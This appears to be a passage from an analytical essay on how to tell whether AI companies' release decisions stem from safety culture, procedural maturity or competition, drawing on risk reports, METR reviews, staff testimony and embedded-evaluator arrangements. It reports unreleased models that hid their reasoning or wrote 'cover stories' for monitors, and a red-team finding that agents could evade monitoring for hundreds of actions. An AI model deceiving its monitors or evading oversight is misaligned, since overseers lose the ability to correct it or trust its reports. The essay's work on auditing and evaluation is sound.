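A threshold can leave a lot of room for judgement, as Anthropic's assessment of how much AI speeds up its own research shows. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that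 "roughly two" would have told readers more.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the more definite view of METR researcher Ajeya Cotra that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic later said so too. Its public wording in August matched its central estimate but left out how close the judgment was. A company that wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing a threshold could make the same omission.

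Vague thresholds do not always indicate immature procedures. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems that exist because experts have not agreed on a method from failures to apply an agreed method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, puts loss of control in the first group, since no accepted method can measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. She adds that companies rarely make structured claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Hacking is easier to test, because a model either breaks into the target or does not, so companies have less reason to leave their hacking thresholds unclear.

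### Decision records, vetoes, surveys and near misses

Most of these tests depend on documents that only the companies have. The most useful would be a dated record of a release decision showing who first proposed holding the model back, who objected, and what each expected to happen. If leaders heeded an engineer's warning when no rule required them to, that would support the safety culture explanation. A memo applying a threshold would support maturity, and one discussing a rival's launch date would support competitive pressure. People sometimes write official minutes with a future court case in mind, so messages sent before the decision would be better evidence than minutes approved afterwards.

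Records of overruled objections would also help. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, and outsiders would learn a lot from how often they have rejected one and how often they have accepted an expensive one. If the group had never objected to a launch, that would be hard to interpret, because people may not raise objections they expect to lose in a culture of "no bad news", which Kroll and colleagues list among the preconditions of disaster. They recommend that organisations accept and reward "curmudgeons", people who criticise almost by compulsion. An investigator could therefore ask what happened to a company's most persistent critics.

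OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason was improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the company had good grounds, the researchers' former colleagues will probably be more careful about what they tell outsiders, including the evaluators OpenAI has invited in.

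Staff surveys could measure directly whether people feel able to speak up, but they can easily look more informative than they are. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of how its staff used AI models. METR objected to the number of people surveyed and to the design and framing of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A survey about safety concerns could have similar faults. If 2 out of 20 employees said they would be afraid to report a danger, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all employees who feel that way would run from about 1 to 32 percent.

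A rise in reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, may mean that a company has become more dangerous or that its staff have become more willing to report. AI developers keep transcripts of much of what their models do, so an auditor could search these for near misses and calculate what share staff had already reported. A high share would be good evidence of a healthy culture, however many near misses there were. A good period to search first would be the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI's staff noticed several warnings.

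### What staff told Axios

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 24 November 2026) contains the most extensive staff testimony of the year, drawn from more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models, far more powerful than their public ones, that many employees no longer thought were safe to release. According to the sources, the models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to control in tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers and other employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

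Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind. Their accounts match what other employees have said publicly, including the Anthropic researchers who issued warnings in September. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* also mentions a former OpenAI safety employee who called the company's safety culture inherently broken and wanted the industry to bring in experts from nuclear engineering and aviation.

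The story is much weaker as evidence about why a company restricted any particular model. Mills does not name the employees, and people who talk to a reporter may be more worried than the thousands of colleagues who don't. She mostly describes Anthropic and OpenAI together, so readers cannot tell which company's staff trust their leaders more. The fear about profit is also a prediction, since the companies were still holding the models back when the story came out.

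IBTimes UK notes that Axios included no response from executives to the charge that they would put profit first, though the companies did reply more generally. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

The testimony suggests that people at both companies raise concerns, at least among themselves, and that many doubt their leaders will act on those concerns. Someone who trusted the internal channels would have less reason to go to Axios. But some sources may have wanted to reach lawmakers rather than their own bosses, and two Democratic members of Congress responded within a day or so by calling for action or oversight.

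Any count of restricted releases would be harder to interpret if companies kept models internal. A company that never sold its best models would look extremely cautious, even if it used them for everything and could not control them. Anthropic's spokesperson made much the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### What embedded evaluators can see

An independent evaluator working inside a company could check what its staff told Axios. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are independent specialists with roughly the access of an employee, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. This would be a large change from earlier practice. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post about the test.

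OpenAI tried a more open arrangement between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack its system for monitoring AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed the weaknesses in its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

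Anthropic began carrying out its September pledge on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or rivals. Evaluators would see that material and publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms for METR and adds that other evaluators would start with less access. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares some of the arrangements.

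| Arrangement | Evaluators | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | METR | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | What OpenAI approves |
| OpenAI, monitoring pilot, July–August | One person each from METR and Redwood | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, without revealing what OpenAI redacted |
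| Anthropic, from October | Six METR staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Findings that Anthropic cannot veto, with narrow redactions that METR can publicly question |
| OpenAI, from November | Six Apollo staff for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, with an explanation of how any redactions affect them |
| OpenAI, from November | Transluce for six weeks | Alignment tests, their results and related documents | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

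METR's access at Anthropic is the most promising source of evidence for explaining release decisions, because METR can publish findings about the company's practices as well as its models. It can't see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The limit on privileged information could matter a good deal, since lawyers may well advise on whether to release a dangerous model, and a company might then treat part of the discussion as privileged.

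At OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule protects the company from rumours, but it might be hard to establish that an objection was overruled without relying on employees' testimony. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second study, in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform decisions to release models. That is close to what someone investigating the maturity explanation would want to know.

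### How far the September pledges have gone

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues they fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are brief, evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's main project covers one large training run, although METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

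Anthropic's record also has gaps. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The review had begun well before the September pledge, and he described the two as separate.

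Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, so its independence matters. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. By contrast, Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

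A full audit would go beyond these arrangements. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine governance records, interview staff and assess how a company makes safety decisions, including decisions about models it uses only internally. They also recommend periodic reviews of safety culture. They define four levels of assurance, place the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest, and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. For some time, then, an auditor who finds no record of an overruled objection will be unable to rule out that the company concealed one.

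### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how far one observation should move someone between the explanations. Suppose an observer starts out thinking culture, maturity and competition equally likely to be the main cause of a company's behaviour. The company then pauses work after an incident. The observer guesses that a pause had a probability of 0.2 if culture is the main cause, 0.5 if maturity is and 0.1 if competition is. (All these figures are invented.) Because the starting probabilities are equal, they cancel out, and the new probability of culture is

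0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.25.

The same calculation gives 62.5 percent for maturity and 12.5 percent for competition. Someone else might reasonably put the first figure at 0.4, because leaders who listen to worried staff would often stop work after an incident. The results would then be 40 percent for culture, 50 percent for maturity and 10 percent for competition. Maturity still comes first, but changing that one guess cuts its lead over culture from 37.5 percentage points to 10.

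That guess would matter less with good inside evidence. Suppose the company's records show that staff argued for a pause before any procedure called for one, and that the probability of finding such records is 0.6 under culture, 0.2 under maturity and 0.1 under competition, whether or not the company paused. The first observer's probabilities for the three explanations then change from 25, 62.5 and 12.5 percent to about 52, 43 and 4 percent. The second observer's change from 40, 50 and 10 percent to about 69, 29 and 3 percent. They now agree that culture is the most likely main cause, although they still disagree about how likely a pause was.

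### When causes act together

The example assumes that one of the three explanations must be the main cause. Suppose the first observer adds a fourth possibility, that culture and maturity acted together, and assigns a pause a probability of 0.6 if they did. If all four explanations start out equally probable, the combination ends up at 43 percent and maturity alone falls from 62.5 to 36 percent. The probabilities change without any new evidence about the company, because the observer no longer assumes that the causes exclude each other.

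Safety culture, maturity and competitive pressure probably don't act separately. Kroll and colleagues describe accidents as the result of several contributing factors and argue that incentives shape an organisation's culture. A company under heavy pressure may promote people who ship products quickly, and after a few years its staff may raise fewer concerns even if no one has changed a rule. Procedures can also strengthen a culture, since giving a junior engineer the right to stop a test may teach people that speaking up is safe.

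OpenAI's August pause may have needed all three causes: investigators who found out what the agents had done, leaders who were willing to stop, and an expected loss small enough to accept. If the lack of any one of them would have prevented the pause, we can't sensibly assign each a percentage of the credit. A researcher could still ask which one was missing at a company that had a similar incident and did not pause.
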